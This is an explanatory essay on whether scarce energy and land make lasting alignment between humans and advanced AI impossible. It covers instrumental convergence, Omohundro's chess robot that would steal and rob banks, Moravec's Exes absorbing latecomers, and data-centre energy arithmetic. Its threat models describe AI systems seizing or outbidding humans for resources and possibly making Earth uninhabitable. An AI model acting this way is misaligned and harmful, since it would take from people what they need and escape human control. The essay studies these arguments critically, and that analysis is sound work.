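# Can humans and advanced AI have aligned objectives when resources are scarce?

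## The question, its terms and the argument

People and AI systems need the same energy, land and materials, and whatever one uses is unavailable to the other. One argument is that lasting alignment between humans and advanced AI is impossible while resources are scarce, because an AI that turned energy into intelligence more efficiently than people do would leave little for human needs.

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of the literature deals with errors, such as a designer specifying the wrong goal or training producing a system with a different goal from the one specified. The argument from scarcity would hold even if nobody had made an error. In this argument, humans and AI are like two farmers who depend on one well and can come into conflict in a dry summer even if they understand each other perfectly. Whether the comparison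 is fair depends on how much of a resource would be enough for each side, and on whether either cares if the other goes without.

### Terms

An *objective* is what a system's choices reliably promote, whether or not the system wants anything. For example, a chess program's objective is to win, even if it would not enjoy winning.

A *rival resource* is one that becomes unavailable to others when one party uses it. Energy used to heat a house cannot also run a processor, and land under a data centre cannot also grow wheat. Knowledge is not rival, because any number of people and machines can use the same theorem at once. The argument therefore concerns only part of what humans and AI might want, but neither can do without rival resources.

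*Scarcity* means that there is less of a resource than all parties together would use. It depends on the parties' goals as much as on the size of the stock, so a reservoir that is ample for a village can be too small for a city.

*Efficiency* is output per unit of resource. Because it is a ratio, it does not measure total resource use. A very efficient machine may use almost no electricity or as much as a power station produces, depending on how much work its operators want from it.

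A *maximiser* is an agent that always prefers more of some quantity. Maximisers differ in how much they gain from further resources. A goal is *satiable* if resources beyond some amount add little or nothing to its achievement, and *insatiable* if further resources always bring substantial gain. An agent that maximises the probability that one particular bridge stays standing has a satiable goal, because although it always prefers a higher probability, extra steel adds almost nothing once the bridge is sound. An agent that maximises the number of bridges has an insatiable goal, because it can always use more steel to build more bridges.

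### Three senses of aligned objectives

In the strictest sense, two parties have aligned objectives when they have the same goal, meaning that they rank all possible outcomes in the same order. Two companies that each want to own a certain mine want the same thing in one sense, but they do not share a goal, because one company's best outcome is the other's worst. They would share a goal if they agreed on who should own the mine.

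In a looser sense, common in alignment research, an AI is aligned with its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, if it is trying to do what the principal wants. It need not share the principal's goals in any deep way, just as a good solicitor need not care about the client's boundary dispute. This definition also doesn't specify who the principal is, so an AI may serve one company faithfully while everyone outside the company does badly.

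The loosest sense requires only compatible outcomes. The AI and the humans want different things, but the outcomes the AI prefers are also acceptable to the humans concerned. "Aligned objectives" without qualification refers to this sense. Unlike the shared-goal standard, it depends on circumstances, so scarcity can affect whether objectives are aligned. Two parties may have compatible goals in a rich year and incompatible ones in a poor year, even though neither has changed its mind.

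Suppose humans and an AI share 100 units of a rival resource. Humans need 10 units at most, and the AI can use at most 60 for its goal. Together they would use 70 and leave 30, so there is no conflict, and the AI's best outcome leaves the humans everything they need.

Now suppose the pot holds 50 units. The parties still want 70 between them, so they are 20 short. The AI wants 60, so it would prefer to have all 50, which would leave the humans with nothing. If the humans took their share first, they would get their full 10 and the AI would get 40, two thirds of what it could use. Dividing the pot in proportion to what each party wants would give the humans about 7 units and the AI about 43. How much the humans get depends on who divides the pot, or on what the parties can agree.

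If the AI's goal has no limit, the parties conflict at every pot size, because the AI would always prefer the whole pot. But a larger pot reduces the fraction the AI gives up if, for any reason, it leaves the humans their 10 units. Those units are a fifth of a pot of 50 and a hundred-thousandth of a pot of a million.

If the goals are identical, the parties agree even on how to ration. Suppose that humans and AI both hold that human needs come first and the AI's project second. With 50 units both would choose 10 for the humans and 40 for the project. With 5 units both would choose to spend all 5 on the humans and to drop the project. Five units is a miserable amount and people would suffer, but they would have no dispute with the AI about what to do. (Agreement is no guarantee of welfare, either. If both parties put the project first, both would accept that the humans get nothing.)

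If an AI does what its principal wants, the 60 units are what the principal has asked it to use, not the AI's own demand. When the pot shrinks to 50, the principal decides what to give up, and any remaining conflict is between the principal and other people.

The effect of efficiency is also less obvious than the argument implies, because it depends on whether the AI's goal has a limit. If an AI with a limited project becomes twice as efficient, it needs 30 units instead of 60. The parties then want 40 units between them from the pot of 50, so a shortfall of 20 becomes a surplus of 10. If the AI's goal has no limit, the same improvement frees nothing, since the AI has a use for every unit saved. The same pot and the same gain in efficiency can therefore end in peace or in conflict, so scarcity alone does not determine whether objectives are aligned.

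### The argument, premise by premise

Scarcity would cause the harm described in the argument only if several other things were also true. The full argument has six premises.

1. The resources that humans and AI systems need are limited and rival.
2. The AI always gains from having more of them.
3. The AI gets more from each unit than humans do.
4. The AI can take the resources, or outbid humans for them.
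5. The AI gains nothing by leaving humans a share.
6. The AI does not care about humans: its objective gives no weight to how well they do for their own sake.

These premises imply that humans get little. Because resources are limited and rival, and the AI always gains from having more, it could use every unit that humans hold. The premises about leaving a share and about care rule out self-interested and benevolent reasons for holding back. Because the AI can take resources or outbid humans for them, it can get the resources it wants.

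That summary left out efficiency, although the argument usually starts there. An inefficient AI that was equally powerful and indifferent would also take what it could, and would waste more of it. Efficiency mainly gives an AI a way to win resources without force. Suppose that a data centre can earn 30 cents from a kilowatt-hour of electricity and a bakery can earn 20. When the price passes 20 cents, the bakery stops bidding and there is less bread, though nobody has broken a law. Even here, "more from each unit" needs a common measure. Money works for comparing the data centre and the bakery, and calculations per joule for comparing two processors, but there is no obvious way to compare a joule that keeps a person alive with a joule that runs a calculation. Some versions of the argument also claim that resources *ought* to go to whoever uses them best, which is a moral claim and needs its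 own defence.

In a market, what a party can pay depends on what it owns and what it produces. A pensioner who produces nothing can outbid a bakery for electricity. This matters because human wages may not last. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, Case (2000) thought it likely that within about forty years most human labourers would be unemployable at any wage. People in that position would have to bid with property, dividends or public payments. Whether an AI could outbid them, as the argument assumes, would depend on who owned the machines and who set the taxes.

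The premise that the AI can take resources by force must also mean that it gains more resources than it uses up in taking them. If seizing a farm would use up more than the farm would yield, an AI that wants as much as possible will leave it alone. The gain from taking what humans use may be small. A reply to the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would give an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources than it would otherwise have, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay an expanding AI by something more like a month than a year. If these guesses are anywhere near right, they change how the argument works without refuting it. An AI with no reason at all to hold back would still take the last billionth, but a very slight reason would be enough to stop it. The premises that the AI gets no benefit from sparing humans and doesn't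 care about them therefore have to hold almost exactly.

According to the reply, people might also die even if the AI had no use for what they own. An industry that grew at full speed could ruin the climate as a by-product, a route the reply treats as more important and more plausible than the construction of a vast shell of solar collectors around the sun. A habitable climate is one more resource in the pot that humans need and that the AI's activity can use up. The premises apply to it as they do to electricity, except that no one needs to take it from anybody.

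### From "humans get little" to "alignment is impossible"

If all six premises are true of some AI, humans get little from it. That conclusion is grim, but it is much weaker than the claim that alignment is impossible. People who make the argument often move from the weaker claim to the stronger one without saying so.

The trouble lies in the premise that the AI does not care about humans. To assume it is to assume that the system is already misaligned in an important respect. An argument that starts there can show how such a system would treat people when resources run short. It cannot show that every advanced AI must be a system of that kind. The pot example makes the same point from the other side, since parties with the same goal agreed at every pot size, and so did a humans-first AI with 5 units to divide. To reach impossibility the argument has to exclude these cases, and for that it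 needs a further premise:

7. No AI powerful enough to take or outbid can have, and keep, an objective that is limited or that gives weight to humans.

This claim covers every possible design, both on the day the system is switched on and at all later times. Its defenders can support it in two main ways. They can appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. Or they can argue that competition and copying will erode whatever objective the designers start with.

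*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a theory of the same name, makes an evolutionary argument about AI systems comprehensive enough to form a machine ecosystem that maintains itself without outside help. It argues that evolutionary pressure will gradually change any such system toward expanding itself, and that in the long run this expansion will make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. Good intentions at the start make no lasting difference on this view, because selection acts on what the machines do, whatever anyone intended. It concludes that a machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, and that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, is not to build it.

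A reply to the post *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* compares the machine ecology, with its factories and non-biological chemistry, to the oxygen-breathing organisms that are thought to have wiped out most of the anaerobic life before them. But it questions whether displacement must follow, since machines do not have to stay on Earth and symbiosis between very different kinds of organism has evolved before. Its central objection is that nobody there had really made the case that a superintelligence could not keep human-friendly values if people managed to find and instil them. The seventh premise requires that case. The other two points bear on the earlier premises. Machines that leave Earth weaken the claim that the parties need the same limited resources, and symbiosis would give the machines something to gain from leaving people a share.

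Supporters of the impossibility claim have the heavier burden of proof, because a single possible design that stayed friendly would refute it. They must therefore rule out every design, including ones nobody has thought of. Even so, refuting the claim would be only modestly reassuring. A friendly design may be possible but hard to find, or companies may find it and build something cheaper instead. The six premises could then still be true of the AI that people actually build and compete with for electricity.

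### Butler and Moravec

Worries of this sort are older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, using the pen name Cellarius, wrote a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants and animals. Butler predicts that people will become the inferior race and will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

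Butler did not at first think this a bad prospect. He expected people to be better off as domestic animals than in their "wild" state, because machines would have good reason to look after them: "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals." People feed the machines, repair them and build their successors. Butler therefore rejects the claim above that machines gain nothing by leaving humans a share. He also gives the machines modest goals. They feel no avarice or ambition, and their attendants supply everything they want, so they are hardly maximisers.

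But Butler thought this dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. People would encourage this, since nothing would please them more than machines that made machines, though he thought the day was remote. Despite its earlier reassurance, the letter ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. If that is no longer possible, Butler adds, this only proves that human servitude has already begun.

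In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) treat Butler's conjecture mathematically. They model AI lineages (families of systems that share the same technology) competing to replicate while depending on human support. They call a running copy of an AI "aligned" if it spends some of its resources on a service to humans, and "self-directed" if it spends everything on its own replication. "Aligned" here describes behaviour, so an aligned copy need not have any goal that concerns people.

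Machines' dependence on humans is not enough for selection to favour helping them. If one lineage makes humans richer, and richer humans support all lineages alike, the helpful lineage does the work while its rivals share the benefit, and selection eliminates it. Selection can still favour helping for a narrower reason. Copies in one lineage share software and computing infrastructure, so one fault can bring down many of them together, and they rely largely on humans to restore them. If humans prefer to restore the systems that have been useful to them, service to humans works as insurance. Lo and Zhao find two limits to this. Selection favours no service at all if human judgements of which systems have helped fall below a certain accuracy. It also favours none, even if those judgements are perfect, once the machines can restore themselves well enough relative to what humans can do for them.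 This second limit is a modern form of Butler's condition about reproduction. The result comes from a model and does not measure how dependent any existing AI is, but it shows that machines' need for humans protects people only while people can direct their help to the machines that treat them well.

Moravec, whose book Case reviewed, had already described a world in which Butler's condition no longer holds. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he expected robots to reach general human competence by about 2040 and to design their own successors. On Earth, only humans would vote, and they would vote themselves an income from taxes on robot industries, "the long, comfortable retirement" of the human race. Laws built into the robot companies' motives would make them trustworthy, and he saw no difficulty in constructing a robot to enjoy its bondage. The robots would therefore lack the power to take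 resources from humans, and humans would have given them a reason not to want to.

Neither protection would hold beyond Earth. Moravec imagined companies whose parent firms had failed, and people who had given up their legal standing as humans to rebuild themselves as machines, spreading through the solar system and redesigning themselves as they pleased. He called them Exes. No human voters would tax them, and the laws built into the former companies would fade as they altered themselves. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, "its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts reorganized to serve another's goals." Moravec thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth before joining the Exes.

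Moravec did not think this was the only possible outcome. He thought that beings with foresight would settle most conflicts by compromise or merger, that a reputation for decency would be valuable to immortal beings, and that some latecomers might negotiate the terms of their own absorption in advance. In the same essay, he calls outer space limitless and says that superintelligence could grow there for a very long time before it had even a slight effect on the galaxy. His latecomers lose their matter and energy even though resources are abundant, because they are close at hand and slower than their neighbours.

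## How much energy there is and what humans and machines need

The argument from scarcity rests on the premise that resources are limited, but Moravec called outer space limitless. Energy is a good test of that premise because the Sun's output, a body's needs and a machine's use can all be measured in watts (W). One watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. Electricity statistics are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year, and one TWh per year equals a constant 0.114 GW.

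### What people need

A human body runs on about 100 W, so keeping everyone's body working would take 800 GW, as Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's share at about 20 W, so all human brains together run on about 160 GW.

People also use energy to heat houses, drive lorries and smelt steel. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, equates 13 exajoules (13 × 10¹⁸ J) with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which is the energy that reaches users. The total is then about 430 exajoules a year, or an average of 14 TW, which is about 1,700 W per person. This excludes the heat that power stations lose.

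Earth receives about 170,000 TW of sunlight, some 12,000 times the energy humanity uses and 200,000 times what human bodies burn. A planet of radius R at distance d from its star catches a fraction πR² ÷ 4πd² of the star's light. Earth's radius is 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is 150 billion metres, so its fraction is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, of which Earth therefore receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W.

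Humans need much more energy than the 800 GW in their food, because plants make food from sunlight very inefficiently. If crops turned 1% of the light that falls on them into food, a generous assumption, then 800 GW of food would take 80 TW of sunlight. Crops also need rain, soil and pollinators, which depend on forests, oceans and other ecosystems that run on sunlight too.

People also need a planet at the right temperature. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the rest, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W, which keeps most of its water liquid and its air warm enough to live in. Keeping Earth this warm takes nearly all the sunlight it absorbs, about 150,000 times the power that human bodies use. People could in principle survive on much less, in heated shelters with food growing under lamps. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what people value, and the answer changes the human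 share of energy by several orders of magnitude.

### What data centres use

Data centres house the servers for AI and most other online services. According to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, they used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, after five years of 12% annual growth. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, their use grew by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, while world electricity demand grew by 3%.

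The world's data centres use 485 TWh a year, or about 55 GW on average, including for work other than AI, such as storing photographs and processing bank payments. This is about a third of the power used by all human brains and about 0.4% of the energy humanity uses.

The IEA's report on AI and energy projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised this to 1,000 TWh if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI-optimised facilities would account for about three quarters of the growth in data centre consumption to 2030. Either projection implies growth of 14% to 16% a year, a little slower than in 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that total electricity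 consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would then account for about 3% of the total and about a tenth of its growth.

Larger numbers in the news often describe capacity, the most power that data centres could draw at one moment. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* puts existing capacity at 120 GW, more than twice average use in 2025. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they initially need.

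All this growth has come while the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year recently, according to the IEA. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But video generation, lengthy reasoning and multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

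*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, compares the fall in cost to James Watt's improvements to the steam engine. It argues that each tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises even though each token (a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes) takes less energy. The IEA's figures for 2025 fit this pattern, but it may not last, because demand for any one use may level off. In the example of the 50-unit pot, making an AI with an unlimited goal more efficient freed nothing for humans. Here open-ended human demand has the same effect, whatever goals the machines have.

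### The physical floor under computing

Hardware cannot become more efficient for ever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to one known value, and the physical disorder it loses must appear elsewhere as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

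*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) says that real computing gives off orders of magnitude more heat than the minimum. For a rough estimate, suppose a chip draws 1,000 W and performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, which are round numbers for a current AI processor. Each operation then takes 10⁻¹² J, about 350 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use about 350,000 times the minimum.

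The real gap is wider, because the calculation assumes the chip works at full speed. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, specifications of operations per watt mislead because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory when a language model writes its answer, and moving data takes more energy than the arithmetic.

The laws of physics allow machines to become far more efficient than they are. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for each erasure of information but not for each task, so better software can keep reducing the number of operations a task needs. A reversible computer, which never erases information, could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built one that does useful work on a large scale.

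### Measuring intelligence per watt

Another claim in the argument from scarcity is that an AI gets more from each unit of energy than people do. Zhu and Zhu point out, however, that a single graphics processor (GPU) draws more than 1,000 W and still falls short of human reasoning, while a brain uses 20 W. This comparison leaves out how long each takes to do a job.

Researchers have tried to measure output directly. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divided the average accuracy of a model's answers by the average power the chip drew while producing them. They tested over 20 language models small enough to run on a personal machine, using a million chat and reasoning queries. Each answer counted as right or wrong. In open-ended chat, an answer counted as right if another model judged it at least as good as a larger model's.

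The best small model of 2023, on a good processor of its time, succeeded on 23.2% of the queries. Its 2025 counterpart succeeded on 71.3% and drew less power. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also divided accuracy by energy instead of power, and found an 18-fold gain, because newer chips finish sooner. The two measures can favor different machines. If one machine draws 1,000 W for a second, another draws 100 W for a minute, and both answer correctly, the slower one has ten times the accuracy per watt but uses six times the energy.

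These measurements cover only the AI processor, so they leave out cooling, networking and the rest of the computer, as well as the energy used to train the model and make the chip. Most of the queries were also single questions, whereas much of the growth in energy use comes from longer tasks. The result also depends on demand, because data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times more accuracy per joule when handling 64 queries at once than when handling them one at a time.

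Later work shows that efficiency and ability are only loosely related. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) found that most of the set-ups they measured used several times more energy than another set-up that scored at least as well, and the worst used 27 times more. Letting models reason before answering multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, and how much it helped varied greatly between models.

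*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives estimates for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. With about 4,000 tokens to reason, the model got 14% right at 0.3 kilojoules (kJ) per question. With about 12,000 tokens, it got 46% right at 2.3 kJ. Accuracy per joule was more than twice as high with fewer tokens, but a system whose goal is correct answers has a reason to use the extra energy.

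By those estimates, even the model's most energy-intensive setting used less energy per question than a contestant's brain. Contestants have three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes per question. In that time, a 20 W brain uses about 14 kJ and a whole body about 72 kJ. This rough comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and raise the contestant, and school mathematics suits machines unusually well. Still, the comparison shows that the brain's low wattage is not enough to tell whether the brain or the model is more efficient.

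*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) proposes a general measure, tied to Landauer's limit, for comparing any physical systems that produce intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if they state where each system begins and ends and which energy uses they count. By that standard, nobody has yet shown whether AI is generally more or less efficient than people, though it already seems to be more efficient on some tasks.

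### If growth continued

What follows is arithmetic and not a forecast. At 17% a year, the growth rate from 2024 to 2025, electricity use doubles every 4.4 years. At the earlier rate of 12% it doubles every 6.1 years. Starting from 55 GW in 2025, data centres would match various other flows of energy after these intervals:

| Flow of energy | Power | Doublings | Years at 17% | Years at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
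| All human bodies | 800 GW | 3.9 | 17 | 24 |
| Humanity's present energy use | 14 TW | 8.0 | 35 | 49 |
| 1 W per square metre of Earth's surface | 510 TW | 13.2 | 58 | 81 |
| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 170,000 TW | 21.6 | 95 | 132 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 52.6 | 232 | 322 |

One watt per square metre matters because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. If that heat added to what Earth already absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm until it radiated the extra energy away. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 W per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this warms the planet by about 3 °C, so an extra 1 W per square metre would warm it by roughly 0.8 °C. All human energy use now adds about 0.03 W per square metre directly, and data centres about 0.0001 W. Waste heat is a local problem today, and energy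 use would have to grow rapidly for decades to make it a global one.

Data centres powered by nuclear fuel would make Earth uninhabitable by the time they used as much power as all the sunlight that reaches it. Earth would have to give off about 2.4 times as much heat as it does now. Because a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the planet would warm by roughly 60 °C, before counting any further effects of the warming.

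If machines did the same work with a tenth of the energy, every date at 17% growth would come only 15 years later. The Sun's whole output is over two billion times what Earth receives, but at 17% growth, using all of it would take only 137 years longer than using all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

No physical law requires growth to continue at this rate, and prices, politics or a lack of further uses could slow it at any point. But if demand keeps doubling, resources that look unlimited can run out within a few lifetimes.

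### Heat, land and space

How much data centres warm the planet depends on where their energy comes from. Fossil and nuclear fuels add heat because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Fossil fuels also release carbon dioxide, which traps far more heat over time than burning the fuel gives off. Sunlight that a solar panel catches would mostly have turned into heat anyway. Zhu and Zhu therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. This is nearly right, but solar power adds a little heat because a dark panel on pale desert sand, for example, absorbs some light that the sand would have reflected.

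Solar power needs land. If a solar farm yielded an average of 40 W per square metre of ground, a reasonable figure for a sunny place, supplying 510 TW would take about 13 million square kilometres, a twelfth of the land on Earth. People would escape most of the warming, but the machines' solar farms would compete with them for fields, or with wildlife for deserts.

Zhu and Zhu expect AI to save energy as well as use it. They define total heat as the heat humanity would produce without AI, minus the heat from waste that AI eliminates, plus the heat from running AI. They think the savings will come first, through better shipping routes and less bureaucracy and conflict, but that an AI economy expanding on its own could later use them up and push the planet past its heat limit. They recommend using the saved energy for more computing only as long as total heat stays at or below its present level.

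They give no figure for the limit, so their equations cannot be used to predict when the danger would come. Earth also has no fixed capacity for shedding heat, since it radiates more as it warms, so the limit is how much warming people and ecosystems can bear. No measurements support the supposed savings from less bureaucracy and conflict. The IEA makes a more modest estimate that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if businesses and governments removed the obstacles to adopting them. That is about 3.6 times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

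Moving computers into space would take their heat off the planet and give them sunlight that never reaches Earth. Cooling them would not be easy, because space has no air or water to carry heat away, and they could lose it only by radiating it. A surface at 300 kelvins radiates about 460 W per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface. Rocket launches also heat the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbiting data centre must run long enough to keep more heat off the planet than its launch added.

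A computer running in cold surroundings has a lower Landauer limit but needs a much larger radiator. Halving the temperature halves the minimum heat per bit erased, but it also cuts the heat each square metre radiates to a sixteenth, so a computer at the limit would need eight times the radiating surface to do the same work. Space has far more energy than Earth does, but only those who can build on a very large scale can use it.

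### Scarce now, plentiful later

Energy that nobody can yet collect does not relieve a shortage, and the present shortage is mainly of equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, with delays of years. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Asianet Newsable reports that developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can support. The IEA does not expect all of it to go ahead. Disputes over who gets the electricity have already begun in some places, even though data centres use less than 2% of the world's supply.

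Such shortages can return at every stage of growth. Demand can double in a few years, but a transmission line may take longer to build, and a fleet of solar collectors in space would take longer still. Until the new supply arrives, machines and people share the same power stations, land and climate. A company that expected to have more sunlight in orbit by 2080 than it could ever use would still have to run its computers in 2030 on the grid that supplies homes and hospitals.

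## Whether an efficient AI would want ever more resources

Whether such shortages keep returning depends on whether demand keeps growing, which depends on what AI systems and their owners are trying to achieve. People who argue from scarcity often describe an AI that "optimises for efficiency", but that phrase can refer to several objectives that require very different amounts of energy.

### Answers per joule and answers in total

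Suppose an engineer can build two machines. The small one draws 100 watts and answers 200 questions an hour, which is 2 answers per watt-hour. The large one draws a million watts and answers a million questions an hour, which is 1 answer per watt-hour.

If the objective is to maximize intelligence per joule, measured here as answers per watt-hour, the small machine is the better choice. Building a second one would not improve the ratio, since two together still give 2 answers per watt-hour.

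If the objective is to complete a fixed task, such as answering 1,000 questions, with the least energy, the small machine is again the better choice. It takes five hours and uses 500 watt-hours, while the large one uses 1,000 watt-hours. Using any more energy after the last answer would count against the objective.

If the objective is the most total intelligence, the large machine beats a single small one by 5,000 to 1. Using the megawatt to run 10,000 small machines would be better still, because together they would answer 2 million questions an hour. A second megawatt would add another 2 million. Only this objective gains from every extra watt. It also rewards efficiency, but efficiency gives such a system no reason to use less power, because it raises the output of each extra megawatt from 1 million answers an hour to 2 million.

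The per-joule objective can reward some growth, because most machines have overheads. If a system uses 1,000 joules to start up and 1 joule per answer, then *n* answers take 1,000 + *n* joules, and it gives *n* ÷ (1,000 + *n*) answers per joule. This ratio is 0.5 for 1,000 answers and 0.99 for 99,000, and it never reaches 1. The system can always raise its score by giving more answers, but after 99,000 it has only about 1% left to gain, so its goal is satiable.

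Designers must also decide which energy use counts. If an AI's objective is to make a finished chip as efficient as possible, and the energy it spends on the design doesn't count, it could run a power station for years to find a design that was 1% better. If all energy use counts, and the chip will use 1,000 kilowatt-hours over its life, the better design saves 10 kilowatt-hours, so it is worth spending no more than that to find it.

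### The rebound effect

Total use can also grow because people buy more when prices fall. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made steam worth using in more places. Economists call it the *rebound effect* when extra use offsets expected savings. If the extra use exceeds the savings, as Jevons thought it had for coal, total consumption rises.

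The size of the effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it takes. If efficiency rises by a factor *k*, buyers want *k*^ε times as many tasks, where ε (the price elasticity of demand) is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Each task takes 1/*k* of the energy it did before, so total energy use changes by a factor of

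*k*^(ε − 1)

If efficiency doubles, energy use falls by 29% when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5.

These figures assume that energy is the whole cost of a task. If electricity is only a tenth of the cost, doubling energy efficiency cuts the price by 5%. With an ε of 1.5, demand then rises by about 8% and total energy use falls by 46%. Lower electricity use per task therefore probably explains only part of the growth in data centres' consumption. People also have reason to use more AI as models improve and chips get cheaper.

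The rebound effect stops when buyers have had enough. An AI that pursues the most intelligence in total has no such stopping point.

### Omohundro's chess robot

An AI might seek resources even if acquiring them isn't part of its objective, because resources are useful for many objectives. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made this case in *The Basic AI Drives*, one of the founding arguments for instrumental convergence. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

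Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) starts from any system that has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. His example is a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, adds that such a system will come to have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by its own standards.

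Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. The chess-playing robot would play better with more computing power, and it could use money to buy books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so Omohundro concludes that it would break into computers and rob banks.

He also expects it to become more efficient, because an improvement takes resources once and brings benefits for the rest of the system's life. Suppose the robot wins 100 games a year on one kilowatt, and a second kilowatt would add another 100. If a better search method doubles the wins from each kilowatt, the second kilowatt adds 200 instead. For a robot with this goal, greater efficiency therefore makes extra energy more useful.

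Omohundro also argues that a rational system will shift resources between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in each. The robot moves a watt from its sensors to its search program if that leads to more wins. By the same measure, a watt that powers a neighbour's refrigerator adds no wins.

But the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, which is already a total objective. A robot that only had to win next Tuesday's game would have much less use for a second power station. Omohundro himself writes that more resources *usually* allow better outcomes, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments of this kind also need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, a tenth spare generator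 might raise the robot's chance of winning by a millionth, and it is not clear whether that is enough to predict that the robot would steal one.

Omohundro does not think the outcome is inevitable. He recommends giving AI systems cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, as societies do with people who lack a conscience.

### What happens to a region that humans value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each of them, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for its goal, is a sum over the regions in their final states:

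U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility. It is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state does not affect the agent's utility. To see what such an agent would do to people, suppose that humans live in a region to which it is indifferent.

The main theorem uses the concept of a *cheap lunch*, a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than it took to make them. If the human region offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the human region. If the extra resources would not help, the theorem doesn't apply, and leaving the region alone can also be optimal.

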